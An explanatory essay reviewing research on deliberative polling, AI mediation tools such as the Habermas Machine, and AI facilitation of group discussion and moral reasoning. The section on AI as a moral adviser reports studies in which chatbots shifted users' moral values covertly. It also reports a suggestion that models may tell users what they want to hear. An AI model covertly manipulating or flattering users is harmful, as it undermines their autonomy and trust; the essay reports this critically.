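The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polling* in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed up one of the best-known examples, America in One Room. In September 2019, a random national sample of 523 registered voters met at a hotel in Dallas. An advisory committee whose members had differing political views had checked the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. From Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime, participants alternated between moderated discussions in groups of about 13 and sessions in which they questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They answered the same questions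 before and after the event, as did a control group of 844 people who did not attend.

Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 of the 47 proposals. By Sunday, their average positions were significantly closer on 20 of those 26. Opinion shifted by as much as 40 percentage points among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. American support for same-sex marriage took 26 years to rise by a similar amount.

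But ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back towards their original views, and what remained of the change was hard to distinguish from changes in the control group. The effect on voting lasted longer. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to the weekend making participants more politically engaged. Some of the gap may also reflect differences between people willing to travel to Dallas for a weekend and people willing to answer a survey.

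Fishkin and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter much if participants' policy views revert, because the purpose of deliberative polling is to tell governments what an informed public would recommend. That is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to consult people. But settling a moral dilemma requires stable agreement, and most of these changes lasted less than a year.

Deliberative polling has also become easier to run. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a 2021 event on climate and energy in which 962 people met by video in 104 small groups. Software moderated the groups, limiting each turn to 45 seconds, prompting quiet members to speak and intervening when somebody was uncivil. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions, and they rated the software at least as highly as people had rated human moderators at other events. In principle, the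 software can moderate any number of groups at once.

### The Habermas Machine

The software in that experiment managed the conversation but did not propose a compromise. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that does. They called it the *Habermas Machine* after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It works as follows:

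1. About five people each spend five minutes privately writing their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements that try to express what the opinions have in common.
3. A second model uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting ballots in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading drafts.
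5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements and selects among them in the same way. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. Tessler and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing popular statements, but they were not professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the originals about two-thirds of the time, so the critiques seem to have helped.

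The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points, and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, as if only one person in every five groups had switched to the majority. The share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Agreement did not change among people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views does not explain the result. But a human mediator may work just as well, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human's statement.

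The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, all the groups discussed the same nine questions. There was some evidence that views moved in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

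The assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. The Habermas Machine does not check facts either, so if participants are misinformed, the statement they agree on may be inaccurate. The surveys measured opinion only immediately before and after the discussions, so they can't show whether the changes lasted longer than those in Dallas.

The machine writes a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes. But participants still have to form an opinion, write it down and read what comes back. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate on people's behalf, observes that AI mediation speeds up the mediator without reducing the work for participants.

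### Criticism of AI mediation

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections to the goal of the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that a system designed to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he did not think people should steer a discussion towards consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that choices about training data, what to optimise and how to combine rankings all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

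Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement. This answers part of the objection, but it also makes high approval weak evidence that a moral question is closer to being settled. A group could unanimously endorse a statement that its members are divided over embryo research.

Another concern is whether the machine treats minorities fairly. In the experiments, minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so critiques increased their influence. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that this influence is only an average, and proposes voting rules that would guarantee minorities some influence in every case. This would matter most on questions where the same people lose repeatedly.

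In their letter to *Science*, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) suggest that participants may trust an AI mediator because they think it is objective and do not understand the choices that went into its design. If so, they might withdraw their support for a compromise once they learned how the system produced it.

### Later trials

Several larger or more recent experiments have tested AI in group discussions, although none of these repeated the Habermas Machine's procedure. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real money among charities, with $7,200 at stake in total. An AI facilitator joined some of the five-minute text discussions. It did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having it.

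Participants most often said this was because it made the discussion more inclusive. But in the transcripts, people's shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before, a mismatch Parisi and colleagues call an "illusion of inclusion". The facilitators also shifted the amounts given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions. In an earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), participants likewise rated AI facilitators highly for drawing people out and summarising, but their experience of the task and the group was much the same whatever facilitation they had.

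Results were better when the main difficulty was pooling facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some facts that the others lacked, and each person's facts favoured a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by sharing information. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI that had not been given the right answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and challenged early agreement. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without AI.

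The AI also made groups more likely to be unanimous, which may explain some of this improvement, because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous. Between them, members held six private facts about the best candidate, but on average they mentioned only 1.7 without AI and still only 2.3 when an AI addressed the whole group.

The charity task had no correct answer and made people weigh one good cause against another, so it was closer to a moral dispute than choosing the candidate with the most good qualities. But five minutes is very short, and the charity experiment used small, fast models that are now more than a year old, so its result does not show that better systems would fail too.

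AI can also help people prepare for a discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to discuss one of three policies, including police use of live facial recognition in public places. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Its instructions were to stay neutral and not press anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

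The groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions, judged by how well people justified their positions, respected counterarguments and tried to build consensus. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the groups that had watched the video. If scores followed a bell curve, about 62% of the chatbot groups would have scored above the average video group. Answering the questions in writing helped less than using the chatbot, which helped most in groups whose members disagreed.

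One weakness is that the same AI model acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards a style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked its scores against those of another model and had people check a sample of 108 messages. The experiment is the best evidence here that AI can improve how people reason together about a contested policy, though a better discussion need not end in agreement.

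### AI as a moral adviser

The chatbot in that experiment asked questions. An AI that gives its own arguments can change people's views faster, but the change may have little to do with better reasoning.

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people about two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They then showed participants AI-generated counterarguments to their answers. More than 30% reversed their judgement in each version. If the AI could talk people out of either answer, at least some of these reversals can't have been improvements.

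In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements. The chatbot made them stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, and they did not notice that it was trying to persuade them. The effect was larger two weeks later. Conversations with a second chatbot that had no such instructions produced no change. The sample was small and the effects were unusually large, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found in preregistered studies that models given a particular moral outlook also shifted their users' moral inclinations.

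Chatbots also influence people's views when they have not been instructed to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six widely used models for about ten minutes. Most discussed policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, while a control group talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls, so the models may have given people some of the considerations they would have heard from experts and fellow citizens.

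Unlike the deliberative polls, however, the conversations did not bring Republicans and Democrats closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have given people the answers they wanted to hear. The spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not clearly more than in the control group.

The experiment therefore gives no sign that chatbots quickly make people's views more uniform. But all six models influenced opinion in very similar ways. If hundreds of millions of people consult models with the same leanings, average opinion could drift in one direction while people still disagree roughly as much as before. An error shared by the models would also be harder to notice, because switching to a competitor would not expose it.

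It is also unclear whether models reason about politics as people do. *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?* (Veri, 2026) describes a study that compared 60 models with 190 citizens from nine deliberative events in which discussion had made the citizens' collective reasoning more coherent. Veri concludes that a plausible answer from an AI does not guarantee that the arguments behind it are good.

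### From a session to a society

These experiments mostly concern the first two stages of settlement:

| Stage | Evidence | Faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | AI helped groups pool what their members already knew | Yes, for existing facts |
| Finding a compromise | The Habermas Machine increased agreement, but live facilitation of the charity task did not | Sometimes |
| Gaining legitimacy | Participants liked AI help, but effects on people outside the room are uncertain | Not shown |
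| Enacting and enforcing | None of the experiments tested this | Unknown |

Even when gathering facts, AI can speed up only part of the work. An AI facilitator can get people to share what they know about social media, for example, but it can't shorten a study that has to follow children as they grow up.

Governments already use AI mainly for this first stage. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a review of 50 cases in 22 countries. The most common uses were analysing large numbers of public comments, answering people's questions and translating.

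How much time faster deliberation could save depends on how much of the delay comes from deliberation. Suppose it takes up a share *s* of the settlement time and AI makes it *k* times as fast. The new settlement time, as a fraction of the old one, is

1 − s + s/k

Britain took twelve years from the first IVF birth to pass a law permitting embryo research, and the Warnock Committee worked for about two of those years. If AI had made the committee's work ten times as fast, the total would have fallen only to 10.2 years. If the campaign that followed the report had been cut short, Parliament might have banned the research instead.

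Deliberation that changes participants' minds also creates a legitimacy problem. A random sample represents the public at the start, but the more its members' views change, the less they resemble everyone else's. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* discusses the philosopher Cristina Lafont's version of this objection, that people left out of the discussion may disagree with its results and not feel represented by them.

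Evidence that small assemblies influence the wider public is limited. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (Van der Does and Jacquet) reviewed 60 studies published between 1999 and 2018 and found only tentative evidence for most effects on outsiders and most lasting effects on participants. *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* (Gastil, 2018) is somewhat more positive, concluding that well-publicised assemblies can influence public opinion and voting intentions. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil) notes that an assembly's findings can improve other voters' knowledge of a policy. That would help most in disputes about facts.

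Alternatively, everyone could deliberate. Automated moderation makes this much more feasible because each group no longer needs a trained person, and an hour is a small commitment. But most people have little reason to study a policy that their single vote will hardly affect, and researchers usually pay participants. At $15 an hour, the rate in the charity experiment, one hour of discussion for each of the 260 million adults in the United States would cost $3.9 billion. If the changes in people's views faded as they did after the weekend in Dallas, people would also have to deliberate again.

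Even when the public accepts a recommendation, someone still has to act on it. Leighninger (2026), in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, finds that over more than three decades, technically excellent deliberative processes have often produced thoughtful recommendations that "quietly go nowhere", while more modest processes have sometimes changed policy. The 2016 bill on warrants for old emails failed even though hardly anyone disagreed with it, so better mediation would not have helped it pass.
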